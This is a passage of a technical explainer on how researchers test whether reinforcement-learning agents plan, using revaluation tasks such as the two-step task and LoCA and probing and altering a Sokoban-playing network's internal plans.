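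### What a result permits

If extra time helps, and the controls below rule out other causes, then the network carries out a computation that continues across ticks and improves its later moves. This is evidence for one of Guez and colleagues' three properties of a planner. It doesn't show that the network meets Bush and colleagues' first two conditions, which are forming plans and evaluating them. Taufeeque and colleagues believe that their network has a plan, but they suspect, with low confidence, that it doesn't compare several plans by value and choose the best.

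If extra time doesn't help, the investigator learns less. The network may finish planning within its normal ticks, or it may already pace when it needs more time. The levels may be too easy to leave room for improvement, or too hard for a few more ticks to help. Long runs of identical pictures may also be so unfamiliar that they disrupt the network's memory. Even MuZero, which plans by design, can fail this kind of test. In Hamrick and colleagues' experiments, raising the number of simulations to 625 lowered the median score.

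The following controls help to separate the explanations.

| Control | How to interpret it |
|---|---|
| Hold the agent on another level for k steps, then switch to the real one | Settling predicts a similar benefit, while planning for the real level predicts little or none |
| Wipe the memory after the idle steps | If the benefit remains, it did not come from computation stored in the memory |
| Add the idle steps later, just before the first push | A benefit here is harder to explain by settling |
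| Repeat the runs without idle steps, using new random draws of the actions | The results show how many levels change from failure to success by chance |
| Test a network with a different design but equal success without idle steps | If only one network improves, a difference in skill is not the reason |

After the switch between levels, a plan for the wrong level could itself lead to bad moves, so an investigator can repeat that control with an empty board. Idle steps should also count toward the time limit in every run or in none, so that one version does not get more moves to solve the level.

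The number of levels matters because the expected effect is small. For a network that solves 77% of levels, the standard error of the difference between two independent runs is about 4.2 percentage points with 200 levels, which is nearly as large as the expected benefit. With 5,000 levels, it is about 0.8 points. Running both versions on the same levels usually reduces the error further, and the investigator should count the levels solved only without the extra time as well as those solved only with it. Choosing the best k separately for each level would exaggerate the benefit, because a network that plays with some randomness gets another chance to succeed with every value tried.

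## Changing a reward or a rule and watching the agent adapt

If extra thinking time improves an agent's play, its network is computing something useful, but not necessarily where its actions lead. Revaluation tests are a more direct way to check whether it computes that. The experimenter changes one reward or one rule, lets the agent experience the change in one place, and then watches what it chooses somewhere else. The emptied food box in the maze was one such test. The search agent changed its route at once, while the table agent had to repeat the trip first.

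Psychologists developed these tests for animals. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) describes the classic version, outcome devaluation. An animal learns to press two levers, each of which delivers food pellets of a different flavour. The experimenter then spoils one flavour, for example by pairing it with illness in another setting, and brings the animal back to the levers. This time neither lever delivers food, so the animal can't discover by trial and error that one has become worse. If it prefers the lever for the unspoiled flavour, it apparently knows what each lever produces. The test needs two levers because an animal that was just discouraged would press both less. After long training, animals sometimes keep pressing the lever for the spoiled flavour, which psychologists call a habit.

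### A worked example

From a start state, action A leads to state s1 and action B leads to state s2. The next step leads from s1 to ending X, for a reward of 10, or from s2 to ending Y, for a reward of 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the value of A at the start is 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the value of B is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

The experimenter now cuts the reward at X to 0 and places the agent in s1 several times. Each time, the agent reaches X and gets no reward. The agent then returns to the start. A simple value learner, like the table agent in the maze, has lowered its entry for s1 from 10 to about 0. But its entries for the start are still 9 for A and 0.9 for B, so it picks A. A planner with a corrected model recalculates both routes, gets 0 for A and 0.9 for B, and picks B.

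An agent can also switch to B without searching if it uses a successor representation. For each action, this agent stores how often it expects to arrive in each later state, with later arrivals discounted. Its row for A contains 1 for s1, 0.9 for X, and 0 for s2 and Y. A separate list contains the reward for arriving in each state, and the agent multiplies the two:

Q(A) = Σ M(A, s) r(s) = 1 × 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9

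Once the agent has corrected the reward for X to 0, the same multiplication gives 0 for A and 0.9 for B. *Reward Bases* derives the general formula by regrouping the sum of discounted rewards:

V = r + γTr + γ²T²r + … = (I + γT + γ²T² + …) r = Mr

Here r lists the reward of each state, T contains the probabilities of moving between states under the current policy, and M is the successor matrix. This version also counts the agent's current state. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* suggests that part of the striatum, a region deep in the brain, may use values of this kind. That would explain why animals with damage there stop adjusting to devalued rewards.

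Now suppose the experimenter restores the rewards and swaps the endings, so that s1 leads to Y and s2 leads to X. The agent learns this on trips that begin in s1 or s2. A successor representation updates only the row for the step it has just experienced, so these trips leave the rows for A and B unchanged. The row for A still contains 0.9 for X, so the agent picks A. The planner uses the new links to calculate that A is worth 0.9 and B is worth 9, so it picks B.

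| Agent | Choice after the reward at X falls to 0 | Choice after the endings swap |
|---|---|---|
| Simple value learner | A | A |
| Successor representation | B | A |
| Planner | B | B |

The results in the last column depend on how far the change is from the agent's choice. If the successor agent kept rows for states instead of actions and looked one step ahead to s1 and s2, it would find corrected rows there and pass. An experimenter can guard against this by placing the change several steps further away.

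*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes an experiment that tested the same two kinds of change with people. Participants learned two sequences of three stimuli, with a reward after each sequence. The experimenters then swapped either the rewards or the third stimuli, and showed participants the sequences from the second stimulus onward. Participants then chose between the two starting stimuli. Researchers have traditionally taken adjusting to either change as a sign of model-based learning, but the successor representation adjusts to new rewards without planning.

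An agent that passes the reward test and fails the swap doesn't necessarily use a successor representation. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* includes a simulated model-based learner that learns rewards quickly (step size 0.9) and transitions slowly (step size 0.3). In the worked example, a planner with the same transition step size would still prefer A after one trip along each swapped route, and would barely prefer B after two. The experimenter therefore has to give the agent enough local experience before testing it.

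### Replaying old experience

A model-free learner can pass both tests if it stores its past steps and learns from them again. One stored record might say that action A, taken at the start, paid nothing and led to s1. After the reward at X disappears, the agent's visits lower its entry for s1 to 0. Each replay of the old record then moves the entry for A towards 0. With a step size of 0.5, the entry changes as follows:

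9 → 4.5 → 2.25 → 1.13 → 0.56

After four replays, A is worth less than B, and the agent switches without repeating the trip from the start. It can also handle swapped endings, because its records of where A and B lead are still correct and its entries for s1 and s2 are new. The records provide much of what a model would, although the agent never uses them to compare future actions. Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020) acknowledge in *The LoCA Regret* that very different internal processes may generate similar behaviour.

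An experimenter can distinguish replay from planning at decision time by stopping all learning as soon as the agent has registered the local change. A planner with a corrected model will still switch, while a replaying agent needs further updates. This control also distinguishes such a planner from Dyna, which could otherwise switch by updating its values between moves.

Replay can also prevent an agent from adapting. If the memory contains old records in which X gave a reward of 10, replaying them raises the entry for s1 again. In the example, the agent will keep choosing A as long as at least one in ten of its replayed records from s1 is out of date.

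### The two-step task

Devaluation experiments change an outcome once, but *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) describes a task in which every trial works as a small revaluation. Seventeen people each played 201 trials. On each trial, they first chose between two options. Each option led to its own second-stage state 70% of the time and to the other option's state 30% of the time. In either state, they chose between two more options, each with its own probability of paying money. These four probabilities drifted slowly, so players had to keep learning.

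The most informative trials are those in which the first choice leads to the less likely state and the player then wins. Suppose option 1 usually leads to the red state, but this time it leads to blue, and the player wins there. A simple value learner raises its estimate for option 1 and becomes more likely to repeat it. A planner raises its estimate for blue, which option 2 reaches more often. If that estimate rises by 0.2, the planner's value for option 2 rises by 0.14 and its value for option 1 by only 0.06, so it becomes more likely to switch.

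Researchers measure the stay probability, which is how often a player repeats the first choice, after each combination of win or loss and common or rare transition. A simple value learner's stay probability depends only on whether it won. For a planner, winning makes a repeat more likely after a common transition and less likely after a rare one.

Daw and colleagues found both patterns. They fitted a mixture of the two strategies to each person's choices, and the median weight was 61% on the model-free values and 39% on the model-based ones. Activity in the ventral striatum, which standard accounts treated as a model-free signal, also reflected both strategies.

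### A model-free network that chooses like a planner

*Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) describes a similar experiment with an artificial agent. The researchers used an actor-critic method to train an LSTM on many episodes of a simplified two-step task. The common transition had a probability of 75%, and the agent made no choice at the second stage. One second-stage state gave a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%, and which state was better varied at random between episodes. The network received its latest reward as an input, so it could use its memory to keep track of the better state.

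The network's stay probabilities matched the planner's pattern. When the researchers withheld the reward input, performance fell to chance.

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, develop this idea into a theory of the brain. In their account, one learning algorithm adjusts a network's weights, and the trained network then runs a second, more efficient learning algorithm through its changing activations. In a post about the work, DeepMind (2018) explains that the network adapted to new tasks even though its weights were frozen. The model-free training rule therefore did not adapt the network's choices during the test.

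It is less clear that the network planned. In the 2016 task, the transitions stayed the same in every episode, and the only thing that changed was which second-stage state was better. So the network could have learned a fixed rule that links each outcome to the next action, such as "after a reward in the second state, choose the second action". A rule like this based only on the last trial would win about 66% of the time, compared with 70% for a player who always knew which state was better. In *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?*, Li and Mattar (2022) also call it unclear which learning algorithm emerges in such networks.

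### Habits that look like planning

Akam and colleagues had already simulated agents that follow rules like this, using a reduced version of the two-step task. Common transitions occurred 80% of the time, and each second-stage state had only one action. One of these states gave a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these probabilities swapped between blocks of trials. Akam and colleagues wanted the reduced version because planning has almost no advantage in the original, where their planner was rewarded on 55.7% of trials and their simple value learner on 55.8%. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also reports that planning does not improve accuracy on the original task. In the reduced version, the planner was rewarded on 64.9% of trials and the value learner on 59.4%.

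One of their agents, "reward-as-cue", treats the last trial's outcome and location as a signal. It uses ordinary model-free learning to learn the best next action for each of the four possible signals (win or loss, in either state). Another agent, "latent-state", uses all earlier trials to estimate which state currently pays better, and has a fixed action for each of the two possibilities. Neither agent predicts where an action will lead, but both produce the planner's pattern of stay probabilities.

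Only the last trial affects the reward-as-cue agent's choice, whereas the influence of earlier trials on a planner fades gradually, so looking further back than one trial can tell them apart. The latent-state agent is harder to distinguish from a planner, because earlier trials affect both in much the same way and both win about equally often. Akam and colleagues could tell these two apart only by fitting both strategies to the choices and comparing the fits.

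In the reduced task, even the simple value learner showed some of the planner's pattern, because of the values it had already learned before each trial. When it chooses the worse option, its preference beforehand was usually weak, so it is less likely to repeat that choice. A win after a rare transition follows 16% of these incorrect choices but only 4% of correct ones, so such wins appear to cause switching even though the agent ignores the transition. Akam and colleagues removed this false effect by adding a term to their analysis for the tendency to repeat correct choices.

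*The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* occasionally reverses the transitions in the task, so that the common destination of each option becomes the rare one. This blocks habits that rely on a fixed link from the location of a reward to the next action. The change is less useful for testing an artificial network that was trained with reversals, because the network could learn to recognize four situations, one for each combination of transitions and rewards, and store the best action for each. An experimenter can make this harder by leaving some combinations out of training.

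### The LoCA test

van Seijen and colleagues built a revaluation test for artificial agents called Local Change Adaptation, or LoCA. The environment has two terminal states, T1 and T2, at opposite ends. A zone around T1 works as a one-way passage, so an agent inside it can't leave without ending the episode. In task A, T1 pays 4 and T2 pays 2. In task B, T1 pays only 1 and T2 still pays 2. All other rewards are 0.

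This small change reverses the best choice almost everywhere. With the grid world's discount of 0.97, doubling a reward makes up for about 22 extra steps. In task A, the agent should therefore go to T1 unless T1 is at least 23 steps further away than T2. In task B, it should go to T2 unless T2 is at least 23 steps further away than T1.

The original experiment has three phases:

1. The agent trains on task A, starting anywhere, until its learning has settled.
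2. The experimenter switches to task B and starts every episode inside the zone, so the agent sees the new reward at T1 but nothing outside.
3. The agent continues training on task B, starting anywhere.

During the third phase, the experimenter regularly pauses training and runs test episodes that start about halfway between the two ends. The score f is the fraction of episodes in which the agent reaches T2 within a time limit. The LoCA regret adds up the shortfalls:

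regret = Σ (1 − fᵢ) × Δ

Δ is the number of training steps between tests. If an agent scores 0, 0.4, 0.9 and then 1 on tests 500 steps apart, its regret is (1 + 0.6 + 0.1) × 500 = 850. If an agent uses its local experience to change its choices everywhere, it scores 1 from the first test and its regret is 0.

In the grid world, an agent that learned a model and fully recalculated its values had a regret of 0, even when it learned the model at a tenth of the usual speed. Q-learning had a regret of about 39,500 steps. Sarsa(λ), a model-free method that spreads each reward back over many earlier steps, had about 14,900. An agent that had a model but updated only the value of its current state had about 1,700, so having a model was not enough to bring regret to 0.

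*Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) identifies several problems with this measure. The time limit and the starting area can strongly affect the score, and in a random environment even the best agent may end up at the wrong terminal by chance. The measure also counts how much training an agent needs in the third phase, when it can learn from direct experience, so the score reflects other skills as well as planning.

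They replaced the regret with a simple classification. The experimenter measures the average return in each phase, usually from starting points across the whole environment, and compares it with the best possible return. An agent is adaptive if it comes close to the best return in both of the first two phases, and non-adaptive if it does so only in the first. If the agent never learns task A well, the test is inconclusive. The third phase is now optional and checks whether the agent can learn task B at all.

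### Why agents with a planner fail

van Seijen and colleagues tested MuZero on a version of Mountain Car, a task in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill. MuZero's best regret was about 2,200 steps, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa(λ), but a perfect planner would have had none. Doubling the simulations per move from 50 to 100 made little difference.

MuZero failed even though it had search and a learned model. Fifty simulations can add at most 50 positions to the search tree, but the goals are around 80 to 120 steps away, so from that distance the search must rely on the value network for information about T1. Wan and colleagues point out that MuZero trains this network partly on value targets stored with past experience. For positions outside the zone, these targets still reflect the old reward, so the value network keeps steering the search towards T1.

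PlaNet could not learn Mountain Car, so it received no score on that task. Wan and colleagues tested PlaNet and DreamerV2, a later version of Dreamer, on a simulated arm with two fixed targets. Both learned task A, but neither adapted to task B. PlaNet searches before every move and Dreamer doesn't, so the difference in when they plan didn't determine whether they adapted.

Wan and colleagues traced the failures to four causes:

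- **The agent updates values only where it is.** News of the change doesn't reach states that the agent isn't visiting, even if its model is correct.
- **The model assumes the old policy.** A model that predicts two steps ahead from one action includes whatever the agent usually does next. In the grid world of van Seijen and colleagues, such a model raised the regret from about 1,700 to 24,900 steps.
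- **A large memory keeps old rewards.** Training mixes them with the new ones, and the model continues to overestimate T1.
- **A small memory loses everything else.** Training on recent experience from the zone makes a neural network forget the rewards outside it.

Both memory problems appeared in DreamerV2. When it kept its old experience, it predicted too much reward at T1. When the researchers cleared the memory before the second phase, DreamerV2 learned the new reward correctly, but its predictions for the rest of the environment became completely wrong.

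Wan and colleagues also tested linear Dyna, in which the value estimate is a weighted sum of simple features. The original version failed because it trained on artificial inputs that matched no real state. When they changed it to train on states the agent had visited, it adapted. Each feature covered only a small part of the environment, so learning in the zone caused little forgetting elsewhere. A version with neural networks did not adapt.

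### Forgetting only what has changed

Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, solved the memory problem by changing which records the agent deletes. An ordinary replay buffer deletes its oldest record when it is full, whereas theirs deletes the oldest record near the agent's new experience. Records of new visits to T1 therefore replace old records of T1, while records from the rest of the environment remain.

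The buffer needs a measure of how close states are to each other. Early in training, the agent acts at random while a network learns to give similar codes to states one action apart. When a new record arrives, the buffer finds all stored records whose codes lie within a set distance of the new record's code. If there are too many, it deletes the oldest of them.

With this buffer, a neural-network version of Dyna adapted in Mountain Car and in a small grid world. In Mountain Car, the buffer held about 30,000 records. The best ordinary buffer held 4.5 million, and the agent still failed to adapt with it. PlaNet and DreamerV2 also adapted in the simulated arm task when they used this buffer. DreamerV2 correctly predicted a reward of about 1 at T1, but it predicted about 2.5 with a large ordinary buffer.

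| Agent | Did it adapt to the new reward at T1? |
|---|---|
| MuZero | Partly, with regret above 0 |
| PlaNet and DreamerV2, ordinary buffer | No |
| PlaNet and DreamerV2, local forgetting | Yes |
| Original linear Dyna | No |
| Modified linear Dyna | Yes |
| Neural-network Dyna, ordinary buffer | No |
| Neural-network Dyna, local forgetting | Yes |

These experiments changed only rewards, in environments that were easy to explore. In the arm task, reaching a target took about 25 actions. If the rules of movement also changed, the distances between states could change, and the buffer would have to relearn which states are near each other.

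Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues write that this kind of adaptation is "impossible to achieve without an internal world model". This is true only if stored experience counts as a model. A Q-learning agent with the same buffer should in principle adapt, because it would have new records from the zone and correct ones from everywhere else. The results for PlaNet and Dreamer also show that LoCA can't establish when an agent plans. PlaNet searched before every move but failed with the ordinary buffer, while DreamerV2 passed with the new buffer although its deployed policy has no programmed search.

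### Choosing a change that the agent can detect

All these tests require the agent to find out about the change. A policy that has frozen weights and never observes rewards can't adapt to a new reward, however well it plans, so its failure wouldn't be evidence against planning. The DRC is such a policy when it plays Sokoban after training. It receives a picture of the board and updates its memory, but its inputs would stay the same if an experimenter secretly made one target worth nothing. MuZero would also fail with frozen weights, because its reward predictions depend on those weights.

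The right test therefore depends on what the agent can take in while it runs.

| Agent during the test | Suitable change |
|---|---|
| Still updates its weights or its model | A reward or transition that it experiences locally |
| Frozen weights, but receives rewards and has a memory | A reward or transition that it experiences within the episode |
| Frozen weights and receives only a picture | A visible change, such as a moved wall or target |

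Before testing the distant choice, the experimenter should check that the agent responds to the change nearby. In the worked example, this means checking that the value learner's entry for s1 has fallen. If the agent hasn't registered the change, the experimenter can't infer anything about planning from its distant choice.

For an agent that sees only a picture, the experimenter can use a board with two routes to the same goal, block the preferred route far from the agent, and check whether the agent's first move changes. On a matching board, the experimenter adds a wall at a similar distance that blocks neither route. A planner should change direction on the first board but not on the second. Repeating the test with the wall at different distances shows how far ahead the agent takes obstacles into account.

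Adapting to a new wall that the agent sees immediately is weaker evidence than a successful test with local experience, because the agent may have learned rules for many similar layouts. The experimenter can use layouts unlike those in training, but a general rule about blocked passages might still work. Bush and colleagues showed that the DRC they studied does form new plans when walls change, but they had to examine its activations as well as its moves.

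## Reading plans inside a network and altering them

To find out whether an agent plans or follows learned rules, Bush and colleagues looked for a plan in the memory of a DRC(3,3). They had trained this network on the unfiltered Sokoban levels for 250 million steps, and it then solved 97.3% of new levels. They trained probes to read future moves from its activations, watched the readings change as the network computed, and then altered the activations to see whether the agent would follow a different plan.

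### Choosing what to look for

A probe finds only what researchers train it to find, so Bush and colleagues had to start with a guess about how the network might store a plan. In Sokoban, what happens on a square depends on the squares next to it, and a DRC's memory has the same layout as the board. They guessed that the network would record its plans square by square, and they chose two facts about each square:

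- the direction from which the agent will next enter it
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it

Each fact has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. "Never" means that the event won't happen again before the episode ends.

Suppose the agent is going to push a box right twice and then up twice, onto a target. The box's current square and the next one are labeled "right", the two after that are labeled "up", and the target is labeled "never". Following the labels from the box gives the whole route. After the first push, the starting square's label changes to "never", unless another box will cross it later. The labels depend on the agent's later moves, so researchers can assign them only after the episode ends.

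### What the probes could read

At each square, a layer's memory holds 32 numbers. A probe turns them into a score for each value k:

l_k = w_k · g

Here g is the list of 32 numbers and w_k is a list of 32 weights. The probe predicts the value with the highest score. It has 160 parameters, 32 weights for each of the five values. Bush and colleagues trained a separate probe for each fact at each layer on 3,000 episodes, then tested it on 1,000 others.

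The probes are small so that they can't work out a route themselves. A powerful probe with access to the whole memory could compute a route from a record of the walls and boxes, so its success would show only that the memory contains the board. A probe that only computes a weighted sum of the numbers at one square can't do this. If it correctly predicts which way a box will leave that square many moves later, the network has probably already worked out the route.

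Some labels are easy to guess from the board alone. For example, no box ever leaves a wall square. Bush and colleagues therefore trained comparison probes on the raw board to measure how much of the score comes from such facts.

Accuracy would be a misleading measure here because boxes never cross most squares. If 90% of the labels were "never", a probe that always answered "never" would be right 90% of the time. Bush and colleagues used the macro F1 score instead. For each value,

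F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For a given value, precision is the share of the probe's predictions of that value that are correct, and recall is the share of squares with that value that the probe correctly identifies. At layer 3, 86% of the box probe's "up" predictions are correct, and it identifies 91% of the squares labeled "up", so its F1 for "up" is 0.88. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for all five values, so rare values count as much as common ones. A probe that always predicts "never" would score 0.95 for that value and 0 for the other four, giving a macro F1 of 0.19.

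Each macro F1 score below is the average of the scores that Bush and colleagues report for the five values. The larger probes take a 3 by 3 patch of squares as input and have 1,440 parameters when that input comes from the network's memory.

| What the probe reads | Agent direction, one square | Agent direction, 3 by 3 | Box direction, one square | Box direction, 3 by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
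| Layer 2 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Layer 3 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Raw board | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.52 |

The one-square probes score far higher on the network's memory than on the raw board. Letting the probes see neighbouring squares as well doubles the raw-board scores but adds little to the memory scores, which suggests that the network stores each fact at the square it concerns. Bush and colleagues also tried simpler labels that record only whether a box will leave a square, not the direction. Probes predict these only slightly better than the labels with directions, so the network has stored the directions too.

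This is strong evidence that the network represents future moves, which is most of what the first condition for planning requires. But the map of arrows isn't quite a sequence of actions, because it doesn't record which box the agent will push first. Also, if the agent will cross a square twice, the map records only the next crossing.

### Watching the arrows appear

Bush and colleagues next applied the probes to every square as the network computed, and drew the outputs as arrows. The arrows usually joined into routes from boxes to targets, and often formed a complete solution early in the episode. The agent's paths contained more mistakes than the box routes, mostly in stretches where it walked without pushing anything. Later moves almost always corrected the mistakes.

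In some levels a route grew forward from a box over successive ticks, and in others it grew backward from a target until it reached a box or met a route coming the other way. Several routes could grow during the same tick. MuZero's tree search works only forward and adds one position at a time, whereas the DRC's convolutional layers can extend many routes at once with no extra computation. Bush and colleagues compare the process to bidirectional search, a standard method that searches from the start and the goal at the same time. Sokoban suits this kind of search unusually well because the boxes and targets are obvious places to begin.

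To test whether these plans improve with time, Bush and colleagues held the agent still for the first five moves of 1,000 episodes, which gave the network 15 extra ticks. They scored the decoded plan after each tick against what the agent later did. The macro F1 score rose over the 15 ticks in all three layers. *Interpreting planning in model-free RL*, a blog post about the same experiments, argues that extra ticks would not be expected to improve the plans of an agent that merely looked up remembered moves.

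Tests on specially built levels suggest that settling activations don't fully explain this rise. Each level has a corridor with a box and a target at its far end, and another target at its entrance with a box beside it. Pushing the nearby box onto the nearby target earns a quick reward but blocks the corridor for good. To solve at least half of the levels, the agent needed no thinking steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, but one, two and three steps for corridors of 6, 10 and 14 squares. If the extra steps only gave the activations time to settle, the corridor's length shouldn't affect how many steps the agent needs.

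A map of reachable squares would also take longer to spread along a longer corridor, so the delay alone doesn't show that the network forms a plan. The decoded arrows give more specific evidence. In the illustrated levels with the longest corridors, the decoded path for the agent grew backward from the far end during the thinking steps. When this path reached the entrance, the arrows for the greedy push disappeared, and the agent then moved the box out of the way.

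### Does the network evaluate its plans?

Bush and colleagues examine the second condition, that the agent evaluates its plans, by looking at routes that the network drops. In one level, the first arrows led a box down a short corridor to a target. The agent could not have finished that route, because the box would have blocked its way to the side it needed to push from, and to another box. Over the next few ticks, a longer route that avoided the corridor replaced these arrows. In another level, the planned routes for two boxes first led to the same target, which was the only target one of them could reach. The other box's route then switched to a different target.

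Bush and colleagues write that the agent "realizes" such plans won't work, but they observed only that one set of arrows replaced another. The network may have predicted the blockage, or a learned rule may have weakened arrows that lead into certain corridors. The evidence is about five illustrated levels for each pattern, all built by hand to make the plans easy to see. They do not report how often the network drops an impossible route, keeps one or discards a good one.

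Bush and colleagues found more evidence that the network computes its routes afresh by changing the levels. The network had trained only on levels with four boxes, but it formed connected routes in levels with five or six. It even formed them when the researchers removed the agent from the board, though on some of these boards the routes later vanished for no known reason. When they added a wall across a planned route after the first move, the arrows formed a detour within the next few moves in all five illustrated levels.

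Removing a wall had less consistent effects. In three of five illustrated levels, the arrows switched to the shorter route that had opened up, but in the other two the network kept its old plan. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network may treat some routes as finished and stop searching, which would mean it doesn't always look for the best route once it has found one that works.

These observations support the second condition only moderately. According to its abstract, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* later found a mechanism in another DRC that cuts back blocked routes. This makes it more plausible that the network discussed here also does real evaluation.

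### Changing the plan

To test whether the plans guide behaviour, Bush and colleagues wrote new arrows into the network's memory. To make it represent value k at a square, they added the probe's own weights to the numbers stored there:

g′ = g + w_k

This raises the probe's score for k by w_k · w_k, the squared length of the weight vector. If the vector has length 2, the score rises by 4. The score is certain to rise, so the experiment tests whether the rest of the network responds to the change.

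The experiment used two sets of 200 levels, each made by rotating and mirroring 25 designs. In one set, the agent could walk to the boxes by a short route or a long one. In the other, three boxes stood next to targets, and the agent could push the fourth to its target by a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. The intervention added "never" to the squares of the short route at every step. It also added one arrow at the start of the long route until the agent or the box had passed that point. The intervention counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

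Each figure below is an average over five probes, with the standard deviation. The random vectors had about the same length as the trained ones.

| Layer altered | Agent rerouted, trained vectors | Agent rerouted, random vectors | Box rerouted, trained vectors | Box rerouted, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% ± 0.5 | 33.7% ± 32.7 | 56.2% ± 1.4 | 31.5% ± 13.9 |
| 2 | 90.1% ± 1.9 | 29.8% ± 36.8 | 72.7% ± 1.1 | 30.9% ± 25.8 |
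| 3 | 98.8% ± 0.0 | 27.8% ± 37.9 | 80.6% ± 2.4 | 4.1% ± 5.4 |

The trained vectors worked better in every layer, and all five did about equally well. The random ones averaged 27.8% with a standard deviation of 37.9 points, so some rerouted the agent in many levels and others in hardly any. A disturbance on the short path may sometimes be enough to rule it out, leaving only the long path. The clearest box result is therefore from layer 3, where random vectors almost never worked. Five random vectors give a rough baseline, and a repeat of the test should use many more, along with trained vectors for the wrong direction.

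The decoded plans show that the interventions did more than directly control the agent's moves. Bush and colleagues wrote only one arrow of the long route, but in the examples they show, the network filled in the rest and the agent followed it to the end. When they left out the "never" marks and wrote only the arrows, the interventions worked less often, especially for the agent's own path. Vectors that were too weak had little effect, and very strong ones disrupted the network. The interventions are strong evidence for the third condition, that plans influence what the agent does.

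### One arrow in place of thinking time

Another experiment used 200 levels with the same kind of corridor trap. The agent solved none of them without thinking steps and the vast majority with enough thinking steps. Bush and colleagues tried to produce the same improvement by writing an arrow into the agent's memory. In one version, the arrow represented a plan to step into the corridor through the target at its entrance, and in another, a plan to push the nearby box aside.

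Both kinds of arrow let the agent solve levels it would otherwise have failed, but they worked best in different layers. The arrow for the agent's path was highly successful in layer 2, where the arrow for the box did no better than random vectors. In layer 3, the box arrow worked much better than the path arrow.

The arrow for the agent's path also provides evidence about evaluation. It contained no instruction about the box, yet the agent moved the box out of the way instead of pushing it onto the target. Something in the network had to use the agent's planned path to rule out putting a box on a square the agent would need. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network detects conflicts between plans in layer 2 or on the way to layer 3. The arrow result is probably their best evidence for the second condition, because it comes from an experiment instead of a selected example. It shows that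 one part of a plan can change another, but not that the network compares the value of complete plans.

### When plans appear in training

If the agent benefits from thinking time because it plans, the stored plans and the benefit should appear at about the same time in training. Bush and colleagues saved the network after every million training steps for the first 50 million. For each saved version, they trained new probes and counted how many more of 1,000 medium levels it solved with five thinking steps than with none. Versions with higher probe scores gained more from the extra time, and this held for probes of every layer.

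Many abilities improve early in training, so two of them could rise together without either causing the other. A better player may also behave more predictably, which would by itself raise the probe scores. A second comparison connects the plans more directly to the benefit of thinking time, because it uses the change in the plans during the thinking steps. The versions whose decoded plans improved most between the first and fifteenth tick also solved more additional levels. This is still a correlation, and the interventions remain the better evidence that the network uses its plans.

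### Forecasts that the network hardly uses

Taufeeque and colleagues borrowed the square-by-square probes for their own DRC(3,3) and used them to test several kinds of forecast. They trained the probes on hard levels and tested them on medium ones. Their interventions made the smallest change that would raise a probe's score to a chosen level α:

h′ = h + p × max(0, α − h · p) / (p · p)

Here h is the list of activations and p is the probe's weights. If the score h · p is 1, α is 6 and p · p is 25, the formula adds 0.2 times p, which brings the score to 6. If the score is already above α, nothing changes. The researchers chose this method because adding a fixed multiple of p had made their agent act at random.

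| What the probe predicts | F1 | Agent followed the change, on average | Agent followed at least one of the alternatives tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4% | 43.7% | 77.8% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box the agent will move next | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target it will fill next | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The forecast of the next box was slightly more accurate than the forecast of the agent's direction, but changing it almost never changed what the agent did. Probing alone could therefore have led an investigator to mistake the forecast for part of the plan. The network may compute this information as a by-product, or it may use a copy stored elsewhere.

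The last column of the table uses a looser test of success. Taufeeque and colleagues added it after noticing that the agent would not push a box into an obvious dead end, whatever arrow they wrote. For the box directions, they tried all three alternatives and counted a success if the agent followed any of them. The agent's refusal to push boxes into dead ends is a further sign that something in the network checks proposed moves, although a simple rule about walls could do that.

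Taufeeque and colleagues' low figures for the agent's direction come from a different test than the one in which Bush and colleagues rerouted the agent in over 90% of their levels. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to force arbitrary directions during ordinary play, when the positions of the boxes usually determine where the agent must go. In Bush and colleagues' levels, both paths led to the same boxes, so the box plan left the choice of path open. When Taufeeque and colleagues used a small level with two equally good paths, changing the agent's arrows on the first step alone made the agent commit to one of them. The agent's arrows seem to matter mainly when the box plan doesn't determine the path.

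The two teams also draw different conclusions about search. Taufeeque and colleagues call their evidence for a plan that causes behaviour conclusive, but say they have "very little evidence" from the network's internals that it searches. They could not find several complete plans stored at once, or values that might decide between them. A probe could recover the network's overall value estimate almost perfectly, but probes on single squares did not reveal separate values for competing routes. Bush and colleagues describe an evaluative search because they saw the network change routes that conflicted or could not work. Both accounts fit a network that builds one plan and repairs it. Such a network would meet the second condition on a loose reading, but not on a strict one that requires comparing alternatives.

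### Plans in a form nobody looked for

Bush and colleagues' success depended on guessing the right concepts. They also tested whether the network stores a list of coming actions, such as the move it will make in three steps' time. The probes for this test read a layer's entire memory and had 10,240 parameters each, 64 times as many as the probes that read the arrows well. Even so, they did only slightly better than probes that read the raw board.

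Bush and colleagues had also assumed that the network stores each fact at the matching square, in a form that a linear probe can read. Both assumptions suit a DRC playing on a grid. But an agent that controls a robot arm may have no grid-like map, and another network could store its plans in a form that only a nonlinear probe would find. If they had looked only for the list of coming actions, they would have found very little and might have concluded that the DRC does not plan.

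## Tracing how the network builds a plan

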